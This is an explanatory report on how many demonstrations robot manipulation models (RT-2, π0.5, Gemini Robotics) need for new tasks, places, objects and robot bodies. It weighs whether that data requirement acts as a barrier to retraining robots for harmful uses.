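# Will larger robot models need fewer demonstrations for each new task, and would that make harmful retraining easier?

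## What a demonstration is and how demonstration needs are measured

Most robots that use a neural network to handle everyday objects learned by imitation. A person performs a task, usually by steering the robot's arms, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. The network trains on many demonstrations until it can produce suitable movements on its own. The trained network is called a policy, and it turns what the robot senses, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Since about 2023, companies and universities have trained ever larger policies on many tasks and many robots at once. They hope that a robot trained on thousands of tasks will need only a few demonstrations, or none, to perform the next one.

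Anyone who wants to retrain a chatbot can type the training examples, but for a robot, somebody has to physically perform the task, either with a robot or in a form that a robot's body can reproduce. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the early generalist policy *π0* (2024), said robots had remained narrow specialists because they had no store of data comparable to the web text that language models learn from, so each new skill took a large collection effort with one particular robot. That effort is also a data barrier against retraining a robot model toward harm, and the size of the barrier depends on how many demonstrations a new task takes.

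### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning, the most common form of imitation learning, treats control as a prediction problem. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup. The dataset is a long list of moments, each containing the camera images, the position of the robot's arms, and the sequence of actions the demonstrator carried out next. Training adjusts the network to predict those actions from the images and arm positions. On the paper's two-armed robot, an action is sixteen numbers per time step: for each arm, three for the gripper's position, four for its orientation and one for whether it is open or closed.

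With demonstrations, nobody has to write a controller by hand or define a score for the robot to maximise, as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) would require. But the recordings must cover the situations the robot will meet. If no demonstrator ever reached for a mug at the back of the shelf or recovered from a slipping grip, the policy has little to copy in those situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that expert demonstrators make this worse in one respect, because they may never make the errors that a novice would have to recover from.

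### Ways of collecting demonstrations

*Physical AI* orders the methods of collecting demonstrations by how close they come to recording actions a robot can execute. Teleoperation comes closest. The operator moves a pair of leader arms, the robot's arms follow, and the recording contains the robot's camera views, commands, contacts and results. Teleoperation is also slow because every collection station needs a physical robot and the operators often need training, as *YUBI* (2026) notes.

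With handheld grippers, a person does the task using the same kind of gripper that the robot has, fitted with a camera. No robot has to be in the room, but the person may move in ways the robot cannot. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used such grippers together with body trackers to teach a humanoid about 130 cm tall, and gave demonstrators a live preview of how the robot's body would have to follow. The robot then succeeded in 17 of 20 trials of a task in which it kneels to pick up a toy, compared with 1 of 10 when it was trained on demonstrations recorded without the preview.

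Video of people at work is furthest from robot action because it contains no joint readings, gripper signals or record of touch. For *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 hours of first-person video by filtering roughly 104,000 hours to remove clips with hidden hands, jerky tracking or long idle stretches. They approximated the hand as a gripper by using the wrist's position and, where the data tracked fingers, treating the gap between thumb and index fingertip as the gripper's opening. In simulation, the arm moves just as the real one can, but the rendered pictures look different from real camera images. Simulated demonstrations are quick to produce, and Fang and colleagues estimate that 500 demonstrations of a task took about three hours on a single graphics card.

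### What an hour of work yields

Fang and colleagues collected 40 demonstrations of two-armed tabletop tasks in two hours of teleoperation, or one every three minutes. Filming people's hands was about five times as fast. Grasping alone is quicker to demonstrate. In *AutoDex* (2026), 500 teleoperated grasps took 9.3 hours of human attention, or about 54 an hour. Teleoperation falls further behind human demonstration as tasks get harder. In *RoboPaint* (2026), it took 2.57 times as long for picking and placing, and up to 5.33 times as long for multi-stage jobs such as clearing a table or folding clothes. For the humanoid, Nai and colleagues report a threefold gain from handheld grippers over teleoperation.

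These figures are rough. *DexViTac* (2026) gives 248 demonstrations an hour with a wearable device and 84 by teleoperation, but its average of 112.3 seconds per teleoperated demonstration works out at 32 an hour. The choice of interface can also matter more than everything else. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten participants tried five tasks with a many-fingered robot hand. They produced 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot arm directly by hand, while with two teleoperation systems they produced 151 and 28 in the same time.

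The recorded hours in a dataset understate the work of collecting it because they exclude resetting the scene, failed attempts and setup. DROID, a public dataset that several sites collected with one type of robot arm, contains 76,000 demonstrations in 350 hours, or about 217 per recorded hour. AgiBot World, a larger collection of mostly two-armed manipulation, has just over a million in 2,976 hours by the count in *OpenWAM* (2026), or about 337 per hour. Generalist AI's August 2026 announcement, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, describes fine-tuning on "5 minutes of data per task", which means about 50 demonstrations of six seconds each. At Fang and colleagues' pace for teleoperation, collecting 50 demonstrations would still take only two and a half hours, whereas 5,000 would take one operator more than six working weeks.

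### The models and their two stages of training

Pretraining is the first, broad training on data from many tasks, and often from many robots. Fine-tuning, which robotics papers also call post-training, continues training on a smaller dataset, often for one task. According to Physical Intelligence, pretraining gives the model general knowledge of the physical world and fine-tuning makes it good at one job. Demonstrations of a new task are normally used for fine-tuning. They can also be used for in-context learning, where someone puts an example in the model's input without changing its weights.

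A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a model pretrained on images and text, then extended to output robot actions. Physical Intelligence built π0 from a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters that could output only language tokens, and added a component that generates motor commands up to 50 times a second. A VLA can connect the word "colander" with the right object before any robot has touched one, but the images and text contain much less information about how hard to grip it.

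A world-action model starts from a model that predicts video. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a VLA. Both take past observations and an instruction. A VLA outputs a short sequence of actions, while a world-action model also outputs a forecast of what the robot will observe. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) stresses that a world-action model is still a policy, whereas a plain world model forecasts the results of actions and needs something else to choose them.

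This design affects how many demonstrations are needed because video with no recorded actions can train the forecasting half. In AffordanceWAM, one of the systems that *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) reviews, human videos train the prediction of what will happen, while robot demonstrations train both that prediction and the choice of movement. A large stock of human video can therefore provide part of the training, but it cannot by itself teach the policy how a given robot's motors should respond.

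### Demonstration need and zero-shot success

Take one model, one new task, one robot and one test. Let S(n) be the share of test attempts that succeed once the model has had n demonstrations of the task. Zero-shot success is then S(0), the success rate with an instruction and no demonstrations. The demonstration need at success rate q is

N(q) = the smallest n for which S(n) ≥ q.

If S(0) reaches q, N(q) is zero. If success stays below q however many demonstrations the model gets, N(q) has no finite value. "One-shot" means n = 1, and "few-shot" means anything from a handful to several dozen.

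A fall in N(q) and a rise in S(0) can occur separately, though people often talk as if they were the same development. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models, one older and one newer, have to hang a mug on a hook.

| Invented figures | S(0) | N(50%) | N(99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 200 | 20,000 |
| Newer model | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |

The newer model needs a twentieth as many demonstrations as the older one at either standard, but it still fails 96 times in 100 when given only the instruction. Pretraining may have taught it to grasp a handle, lift, and approach a hook, but not the particular tilt that gets the mug onto the hook, which it learns from a few demonstrations.

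The hundredfold difference between the last two columns comes from the curve behind the table, in which failures shrink as n to the power −0.85, where n is the number of demonstrations. Going from 50% success to 99% means cutting failures from 50% to 1%, a factor of fifty. If failures shrank in inverse proportion to n, that would take fifty times as many demonstrations. On the table's slightly slower curve, it takes a hundred times as many. Real robots may not follow any such curve, but their last failures tend to come from rare situations, which also appear in few of the recordings.

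The gap between low zero-shot success and high success after training also appears in practice. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, a model that Ma and colleagues pretrained on human and robot data together succeeded 13.94% of the time zero-shot. After post-training on robot demonstrations, it reached 92.70% in clean scenes and 84.60% in randomised ones. The zero-shot rate may be low partly because the simulated images, as well as the tasks, were unfamiliar to the model.

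Papers rarely report results as S(n) or N(q), and converting them can go wrong in three ways. One is that some scores include partial credit. Fang and colleagues report both a success rate, which counts only finished tasks, and a progress rate, which gives points for sub-goals. Physical Intelligence scored π0 with partial credit, so clearing half the objects from a table earned 0.5. A model can average 50% on such a scale without ever finishing a task.

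The measurement also depends on which demonstrations are counted. With 80 robot demonstrations per task, Fang and colleagues' method reached 62.5% success in scenes it had not seen, against 8.8% for training on those 80 alone. Their pretraining had also used 500 human and 500 simulated demonstrations of each of the same tasks. The 62.5% is therefore S(80) if only robot demonstrations are counted, but S(1,080) if every recording of the task is included. Both counts are legitimate, though headlines are likely to give only the smaller one.

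The last is the number of trials. A robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 could, by the usual 95% standard, still have a true success rate as low as about 86%. Establishing a 99% success rate takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and most robotics papers report a few dozen per task at most. Published values are therefore much more informative about N(50%) than about N(99%).

### Five kinds of novelty

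A demonstration need always refers to something new, and "new" can mean many things. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) distinguish 22 ways a task can differ from the training data, sorted by whether the change affects what the robot sees, the instruction, or the movement an expert would make. Five broad kinds of change are enough to describe most published results.

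- **A new place.** The counter has another colour, or strangers' clutter surrounds the sink. If the heights and distances match, the right movement stays the same, and a zero-shot test measures how well the policy copes with unfamiliar images. The model may have had hundreds of demonstrations of the same task in other rooms.
- **A new wording.** "Pick up the carrot" becomes "pick up object in sink". Here the robot has demonstrations of the movement itself, and only the link from the words to the movement is untested.
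- **A new object.** A courgette replaces the carrot. Its look and its name change, and often the grip has to change as well, though usually not by much. Zero-shot means that no demonstration featured this object, while plenty may have featured similar ones.
- **A new movement.** The robot has picked up bottles and now has to rotate one. This is the demanding sense of the term, because the policy must produce motions that nobody demonstrated for this task. It is also the hardest to verify, since someone has to show that nothing similar was in the pretraining data. After a surprising use of a dustpan, Generalist AI searched nearly 1.9 million scenes for the closest matches, and even then claimed novelty only to the best of its knowledge.
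- **A new robot body.** The arm or the hand changes. The task can be thoroughly familiar from other machines, so zero-shot means no demonstrations on this body, and the difficulty lies in carrying the motion over.

The phrase "zero-shot sim-to-real" confuses newcomers because it usually describes a policy that trained on the same task in simulation, perhaps on thousands of examples, and then ran on a real robot without further data.

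Some evidence suggests that a model's skill at handling one kind of novelty is a poor predictor of its skill at handling another. Gao and colleagues tested three open VLAs on four kitchen tasks and 55 variations of them, in 885 trials. The models had first trained on 10 or 50 demonstrations of each original task, so only the variations were new. Changes that affected only the image generally reduced performance less than changes that required different behaviour, except when the camera was moved. Across models, results on different visual changes correlated at 0.84 on average, while results on changes from different categories correlated at 0.02. These averages come from a few models built on 2024 designs, and newer systems do better in absolute terms. They are still a good reason not to treat a high score in unfamiliar kitchens as evidence that a robot can make a movement nobody has shown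 it.

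## RT-2 and π0.5: new instructions and new homes with familiar movements

In July 2023 Google DeepMind presented RT-2, a robot model that could follow instructions containing words and ideas absent from its robot data. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, which could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. As of late 2026, later models, including π0.7, have gone further, but these two are still worth studying. They needed no new demonstrations for some changes of place, object or wording, and both teams described their training data well enough for outsiders to see that the movements were not new.

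### The movements in RT-2's training data

RT-2 learned from demonstrations that Google had collected for a smaller predecessor, RT-1. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes about 130,000 of them, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. Each robot had a wheeled base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper, and worked in mock-ups of office kitchens. Every demonstration came with a written instruction, such as "pick iced tea can". There were 744 different instructions, with an average of about 175 demonstrations each.

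The 744 instructions differed almost entirely in which objects they involved. Of these, 337 were for moving one object near another, 130 for picking something up, 84 for putting something into a container, and 162 for taking something out of a container and setting it on the counter. Those four skills account for 713 instructions. The other 31 covered standing bottles upright, knocking them over, opening and closing drawers, and nine additional tasks such as opening a jar of pistachios.

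RT-1 succeeded in 97% of tests on instructions from its training set and in 76% of tests on 21 instructions it had never received. The new instructions paired known verbs with known nouns in new ways, so the 76% figure is limited evidence of zero-shot ability. If the researchers held out "pick up the apple", for example, the robot had still handled apples and picked up other objects.

### Actions written as text

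A vision-language model takes in an image and text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) made robot control fit that format. At each step, the model outputs eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the robot should stop, three give the distance to move the gripper along each axis, three give the rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens. For everything except the stop command, the researchers divided the quantity's fixed range into 256 equal bins, and each number identifies the bin to use.

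The researchers built RT-2 on two existing vision-language models. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those to encode the robot's actions. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens for this purpose. Each training example consisted of a camera image, a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and a string of numbers as the answer. Ordinary web examples had the same form, such as a question about the colour of a bus with the answer "red".

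Robot examples and web examples could therefore go into the same training batches. Robot data made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version and about two thirds for the PaLM-E version. The web data stayed in the mix because a model trained only on robot data tends to forget some of what it learned before. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, far too many to run on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent commands over the network one to three times a second.

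### RT-2's results without new demonstrations

The researchers ran about 6,000 trials comparing RT-2 with RT-1 and other models trained on the same robot data. They split the tests for each kind of novelty into an easier and a harder set. The harder objects included toys and other things that were difficult to grip. The easier environment was a kitchen sink, and the harder one was an office desk with monitors.

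| Success rate, easier / harder set | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| New objects | 31% / 43% | 70% / 62% | 84% / 76% |
| New backgrounds | 71% / 9% | 96% / 48% | 75% / 71% |
| New environments | 26% / 14% | 63% / 35% | 36% / 33% |
| Average of the unseen sets | 32% | 62% | 62% |

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, but about twice as good when something looked different. At the office desk, both versions of RT-2 still failed about two times in three at jobs such as picking up a stapler or moving an apple near a keyboard. The PaLM-E version may have had a small advantage, because its earlier training included robot images, without movements attached, that were similar to some of the test scenes.

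RT-1 scored 76% on new instructions in its own paper and 32% on unseen conditions in the RT-2 paper. The first test recombined things from the robot's training data, while the second used objects, surfaces and rooms that were not in that data.

The tests that attracted the most interest measured what Brohan and colleagues call emergent skills, abilities that came from the web data and were absent from the robot data. Each model attempted each of 38 instructions five times. Some instructions required the robot to recognise a symbol, as in "move apple to 3". Others needed a little reasoning, such as adding two and one, choosing a healthy snack, or understanding an instruction in Spanish. The rest asked the robot to take a drink can to a picture of a particular person.

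| Success rate | Symbols | Reasoning | Recognising people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 16% | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X) | 82% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E) | 36% | 43% | 43% | 40% |

The PaLI-X version was much better with symbols, while the PaLM-E version was slightly better at arithmetic, scoring 35% against 25%. The researchers attribute the arithmetic result to what each model learned before training on robot data. Both versions were trained on the same robot demonstrations, so the differences are good evidence that the new abilities came from the web training.

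However, all 38 instructions involve only picking something up or moving it next to something else. To take a can to a photograph of a celebrity, the robot must recognize the celebrity, but its arm does what it did in the hundreds of training instructions about moving one object near another. In the most quoted example, the researchers briefly trained a variant of RT-2 to write a short plan before acting, and it chose a rock as an improvised hammer. It only had to pick the rock up, not hammer with it, and it had already learned to pick up cans and apples.

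RT-2 also provides some early evidence that larger models have higher zero-shot success on these kinds of novelty. With 5 billion parameters and no web pretraining, the PaLI-X design averaged 9% on the unseen sets. Starting from the web-trained model raised that to 42%, and keeping web data in the mix during robot training raised it to 44%. The 55-billion-parameter version reached 52% without web data in the mix and 63% with it. With web data in the mix, the model eleven times larger scored 19 points higher after training on the same robot demonstrations.

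### Understanding an instruction and having the movement for it

To carry out an instruction, a robot has to work out which things the words refer to and what result the user wants, then produce a movement that achieves it. Web images and text are far better for learning to interpret instructions than for learning to produce movements.

Brohan and colleagues did not expect the web data to give the robot new motions, and they concluded that it had not. The robot could use its physical skills in new ways, but those skills were still limited to the ones in the robot data. They found that RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and gripping an object by a specific part such as its handle. They reported these failures without success rates, so it is unclear how far short the model fell. The failures are consistent with the training data, which included no wiping or folding.

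Two failures in another set-up show the gap more precisely. Researchers asked a smaller RT-2 model, trained to push blocks around a table, to push other objects. The robot went to the right object both times, but the model had only learned how blocks respond to pushing. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana moved in the wrong direction because its centre of mass was far from the point of contact.

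Google DeepMind's *RT-2* announcement described the problem as having to collect robot data first-hand "across every object, environment, task, and situation". RT-2 reduced the need for separate data on each object and, less reliably, on each environment. It helped with new tasks only when they used familiar movements for a new purpose. The researchers attributed this limit to the narrow range of skills in their dataset, and suggested that videos of people might eventually supply new ones.

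### The training mix behind π0.5

π0.5 addressed RT-2's weakness with new places. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, wanted a robot that could do household jobs lasting several minutes in a home it had not seen, without first collecting data in every sort of home. Their robots had two arms, a wheeled base and a body that could rise and lower, and they collected about 400 hours of demonstrations with such robots in about 100 homes. That comes to roughly four hours per home.

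They combined this with several other kinds of data:

- demonstrations by one or two arms fixed in place, which are lighter and easier to transport, so the team could take them to a wider range of homes;
- laboratory demonstrations from many types of robot, covering jobs from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans, together with a public collection called Open X-Embodiment;
- labels in which people had written out the steps of longer jobs, such as "pick up pillow" during the cleaning of a bedroom;
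- web images with captions, questions and answers, and the locations of objects;
- records of people coaching the robot through a job in words, one step at a time, while it carried out each step with movements it had already learned.

In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. The 400 hours of data from those robots still mattered, because the second phase dropped the laboratory robots and took its movement examples only from the mobile robots and the fixed arms in homes.

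Size cannot explain why π0.5 improved on π0, Physical Intelligence's previous model. Their transformer networks had the same dimensions, and π0.5 was less than a tenth the size of the largest RT-2. With the same robot data and a comparable amount of training, π0.5 still did significantly better than π0 in unfamiliar rooms. The differences were the web data, the step labels and the training method. A robot model that is "larger" in the way that affects how many demonstrations it needs may therefore be one with more varied training, not just more parameters.

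### Choosing a step in words, then moving

π0.5 handles a long job in two stages. Given "clean the bedroom" and the current camera images, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then uses the images and that subtask to produce one second of movement, made up of 50 small steps. It keeps updating the subtask as the room changes, though less often than it updates the movements. In simplified form, the calculation is

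P(subtask and movement | images, instruction) = P(subtask | images, instruction) × P(movement | images, subtask).

The last term does not contain the original instruction. The stage that moves the arms receives the next step, such as picking up a pillow, but not the overall goal of a clean bedroom. The two stages can therefore learn from different data. Web images and coaching help the model choose a sensible next step, and demonstrations from other robots help it carry out that step. A long, unfamiliar job also becomes easier if it breaks down into short, familiar ones.

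Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks while keeping the movement stage the same. π0.5's own choices gave the best results, better even than a human expert's. Those of GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gave the worst, although the researchers had given it a description of the job and a list of common subtasks to choose from. GPT-4 presumably had the general knowledge needed to tidy a kitchen, but planning for a robot also takes experience of which step that robot can usefully attempt next, which GPT-4 lacked. Removing the coaching data also hurt performance significantly, even though it made up only about 11% of the step-choosing examples from mobile robots.

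### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that had contributed no training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, an item in a drawer, and laundry in a basket, with ten trials for each task. Many of these tasks took two to five minutes. In other demonstrations, the robot worked on a whole kitchen or bedroom for 10 to 15 minutes. They report that it succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home, and that its results in mock rooms predicted its results in real ones fairly well.

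Their scores, like π0's, give partial credit, so they are not the percentage of jobs completed. Moving four dishes into the sink, for example, is worth eight points, one for picking up each dish and one for getting it into the sink.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) announcement also gives results for a separate test, in which the robot had to pick a named object from five on a kitchen counter and put it in a drawer. The team included kinds of objects that were not in the training data: a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. They placed the target further away than the other objects so that a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about one time in five. The announcement also reports results after the team retrained the model without parts of the data.

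| Training data | Chose the right unfamiliar object | Put it in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in homes | 33% | 31% |

Removing web data mostly made the robot choose the wrong object. It made no statistically significant difference to the longer household jobs, where the objects were more familiar. Both results would be expected if web data mainly teaches a robot what things are. Removing the data from laboratory robots hurt the robot's movements as well as its choice of objects, and it failed to finish about a quarter of the attempts in which it had chosen correctly.

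The last row fits this pattern less well. Without the data from fixed arms, the model still had all of its web data, but it chose the right object little more often than chance. When it did choose correctly, it nearly always finished the task. Besides web data, a robot also seems to need plenty of robot experience in varied homes before it can connect what it knows about objects with what it should reach for.

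### From 3 training homes to 104

Collecting data in 100 homes is expensive, so the team measured how performance changed with the number of homes. They first trained a model on data from non-mobile robots. They then trained copies of it on mobile-robot demonstrations from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and tested each copy in mock homes absent from all the training data. Every copy was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so adding locations increased the variety of the data but not the amount.

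Average performance on four jobs (the three above and making a bed) generally rose with the number of locations. Lin and colleagues had already described a similar relationship for simpler tasks as a power law. The model also got better at picking up named objects, and improved faster with familiar kinds of object than with unfamiliar ones.

The most informative comparison was with a model trained on demonstrations from the test homes themselves, which shows how well the robot could do if the home were not new. The model trained on 104 other locations performed about as well. In the terms of the previous section, S(0) in a new home had risen to roughly the success rate after home-specific training, so for these jobs a demonstration in the customer's own kitchen would have improved performance very little.

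The results were much worse when Black and colleagues skipped the broad first phase and trained the model only on data from the 104 locations. They were also much worse when the model trained only on data from the test homes, so demonstrations from the right home did not make up for a lack of broad training.

"About as well" is only approximate, however. The standard comparison used 40 trials per model, ten for each job, so even a ten-point gap could easily be chance. The result also covers only four jobs, in homes presumably not too different from the training homes. It is still a stronger test than most in this field, because it directly compares a model trained without demonstrations from the new setting with one trained on them.

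### Which demonstrations became unnecessary

The four household jobs in the π0.5 tests were all in the model's training data. Black and colleagues state in an appendix that the tasks were familiar, while the scenes and arrangements were new. Physical Intelligence also said in its announcement that the model's goal was "not to accomplish new skills or exhibit high dexterity". The robot had learned to put dishes in sinks in about 100 homes and then did so in a new one.

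| What was new | RT-2, with no new demonstrations | π0.5, with no new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Partial: 36–63% at a sink, 33–35% at a desk | Roughly equal to training in the test homes |
| Wording | 40–60% on symbols, reasoning and people | Simple commands naming unfamiliar objects |
| Object | 62–84% | 94% for five unfamiliar kinds |
| Movement | Poor at wiping, tool use and folding | Not tested |
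| Robot body | Not tested | Not tested |

RT-2's developers saw it fail at new movements, but π0.5's developers did not test for them, so we can't say that π0.5 is unable to make an unfamiliar movement. Black and colleagues write that, with more training locations, the model "starts to generalize to task categories that were not present in the training data". But the experiment behind that claim varied the objects, and putting safety goggles in a drawer takes much the same movement as putting tongs there.

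Some of π0.5's failures hint that it had trouble when a new home required a physically new movement. It persistently struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard for the robot to open. An unusually shaped handle is a new object, but it may also require a grip or pull that nobody demonstrated. Testing this properly would require removing every example of a movement, such as wiping, from all of the robot data and then asking the robot to perform it, which neither team did.

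Data from other robot bodies helped π0.5 considerably, but the two types of mobile robot in its tests had also supplied demonstrations. An experiment with RT-1 suggests that these demonstrations mattered because data from another robot is useful only once the model has learned to control the robot it is running on. Brohan and colleagues tested whether 209,000 successful grasps by a different robot arm, picking objects out of a bin, would help the RT-1 robot with a similar job. The robot succeeded 0% of the time when the model was trained only on the other arm's data, 22% with only its own kitchen demonstrations, and 39% with both.

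Neither paper measured N(q), the number of demonstrations needed, for a new movement. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0, it predicted that a generalist policy would need only a little data from each robot and each application. π0.5 supported that prediction for homes, but did not show how many demonstrations an unfamiliar task would take. By early 2025, the need for data therefore offered little protection against harmful uses that required only familiar movements in a new setting, since these might need no retraining. For new movements, neither model provided evidence that this barrier had gone.

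## Gemini Robotics: how many examples a new task or a new robot body takes

Between March 2025 and November 2026, Google DeepMind released five versions of Gemini Robotics, a family of VLAs built on its Gemini models. For the first version, it published how success on a new task rises with the number of demonstrations, a measurement missing for RT-2 and π0.5. For later versions, it published figures for new robot bodies and for a job in a car factory. DeepMind made nearly all of these measurements itself and changed the tests as the robots improved, so the figures are hard to compare directly.

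### Short and long tasks in the first version

DeepMind trained the first model on thousands of hours of teleoperated demonstrations covering thousands of tasks. It had collected them over a year with ALOHA 2, a robot with two arms and simple grippers. The researchers then chose eight short tasks whose demonstrations the model had never seen, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the model's technical report. These included drawing a card from a dealing machine, pressing the lid onto a food container, zipping up a lunch box, and making the first fold of an origami fox.

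Gemini Robotics reports fine-tuning the model on 5, 20 or 100 demonstrations of each of eight tasks. With at most 100 demonstrations, the robot succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven tasks, so N(70%) was no more than 100 for those seven. It succeeded every time on two of them. A hundred demonstrations came to between 15 minutes and an hour of recordings, depending on the task.

These numbers are imprecise because the researchers ran only ten trials for each point on the curve. A robot that succeeds 8 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Some of the tasks were also similar to ones in the model's training data. For example, the model was tested on zipping up a lunch box, and its training data seem to have included unzipping a lunch bag and putting a snack bar in the bag's pocket.

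For comparison, DeepMind trained its own copy of π0 on the same data. That copy did slightly better at drawing a card and squeezing out salad dressing, and learned to pour lettuce from fewer demonstrations. Gemini Robotics was ahead on the origami fold and the lunch-box tasks. The researchers attribute this lead to its more powerful vision-language model. If they are right, a stronger model reduces the number of demonstrations needed mainly for difficult tasks, and makes little difference for pouring lettuce.

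The eight short tasks were pieces of longer jobs. DeepMind also fine-tuned the model on some of those jobs in full, using between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations for each. Average success over six jobs was 79%, and the robot packed a whole lunch box, which takes over two minutes, in all 20 of its trials. When the researchers trained the same design on these demonstrations alone, without the year of varied robot data, it failed every trial of every job.

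A long job needs more demonstrations partly because errors accumulate. Packing the lunch box takes about eight steps, including bagging a slice of bread, sealing the bag and closing the grape container. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and one failure ruins the job, the robot finishes only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its attempts. To finish 80% of them, it needs about 97% success on every step. The long jobs therefore require roughly N(97%) for each step, while the test of short tasks measured N(70%). DeepMind used 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations for each long job but gives no results with fewer, so the robot may not have needed that many.

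### The planning model and the action model

Gemini Robotics combines an action model (the VLA), which moves the robot, with a planning model called Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"). The planning model is a vision-language model that DeepMind trained further to locate objects, judge space and plan tasks. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, wrote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (2025) that the planning model gives the action model one instruction at a time in ordinary language and watches for each step to succeed before moving on. It can also look things up on the web.

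The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planning model checks the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can also generate smaller instructions, such as moving the gripper to the left, before it acts.

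π0.5 used a single network both to choose the next step and to carry it out. With separate models, DeepMind can improve the planning without collecting any robot data, but somebody still has to demonstrate any step that the action model cannot perform.

DeepMind also tested how well the first planning model could control a robot without an action model. It had no training on robot actions. In one test, it wrote code that called ready-made functions for moving the arms and grippers. In a second test, which relied on in-context learning, the researchers put ten demonstrations of the task into its input as text and had it write out the path of the grippers directly.

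| Success on a real robot | No demonstrations, writing code | Ten demonstrations in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a banana | 30% | 70% |
| Folding a dress | 0% | 56% |
| Wiping | 44% | 67% |

Each figure comes from nine or ten trials, and the two methods differ in more than the demonstrations, so the table shows only roughly how much ten examples helped. Examples did not always help, since in simulation, success at placing a bowl on a rack was 60% with code and 36% with examples. Still, a model without robot training folded a dress five times out of nine after ten examples, which suggests that general knowledge of objects and space can replace some demonstrations.

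### Motion transfer

The first version of Gemini Robotics learned from one type of robot, and DeepMind had to fine-tune it separately for any other. For version 1.5, DeepMind trained a single model on demonstrations from three robots: ALOHA, a pair of Franka industrial arms, and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. It named the training method "motion transfer". The technical report mostly describes the method's purpose, which is to align the data from different robots so that the model learns what their movements have in common.

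The researchers tested each robot on tasks that had been demonstrated only on another robot. ALOHA could perform tasks demonstrated only on the Franka arms, and the Franka arms could perform tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA. Apollo could perform some tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA. Models trained on only one robot's data did poorly on these tests.

DeepMind also trained models on all three robots' data without motion transfer, to separate the method's effect from that of the extra data.

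- ALOHA already had a large dataset, and simply adding the other robots' data did less for it. Motion transfer made the added data more useful.
- The Franka arms had a moderate amount of data. They benefited from the other robots' data and again from motion transfer.
- Apollo had the least data and gained the most from the other robots' demonstrations, but motion transfer added little. The researchers suggest that a humanoid may differ too much from the other two for the method to align them well.

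In these tests, the model had no demonstrations of the task on the robot being tested. But it had trained on demonstrations of other tasks from all three robots, so it had already learned to control each of them. Google's RT-1 experiments found something similar in 2022, when another arm's data was useless by itself but helped when combined with the robot's own. Motion transfer lets a model apply what it learned about a task on one robot to another, but these tests don't show that it can control a robot it has never trained on.

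### Adapting to a new robot

DeepMind has also published figures for unfamiliar robot bodies, but few are complete. It adapted the first version of Gemini Robotics to the Franka arms using what it called "a small amount of data". The robot then averaged 63% on four industrial tasks, including inserting an electrical plug and fitting a belt onto pulleys, with 20 trials per task.

In June 2025 DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version that runs on the robot's own computer without a network connection. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) reports that it could learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. On seven tasks, with fewer than 100 demonstrations each, its success rate averaged about 68%, compared with 80% for the cloud version and about 53% for the best earlier on-device model. DeepMind also adapted On-Device to the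 Franka arms and to Apollo, but the announcement gives neither a demonstration count nor a success rate for either robot.

The fullest test on a new body came a year later, in *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). The group was based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, but two of its ten members worked at DeepMind. They adapted On-Device to the Unitree G1, a humanoid that has to keep its balance while it uses its hands. They recorded two hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks and sent them to Google, which returned a fine-tuned model without giving the group access to its weights. They also fine-tuned π0.5 on the same demonstrations.

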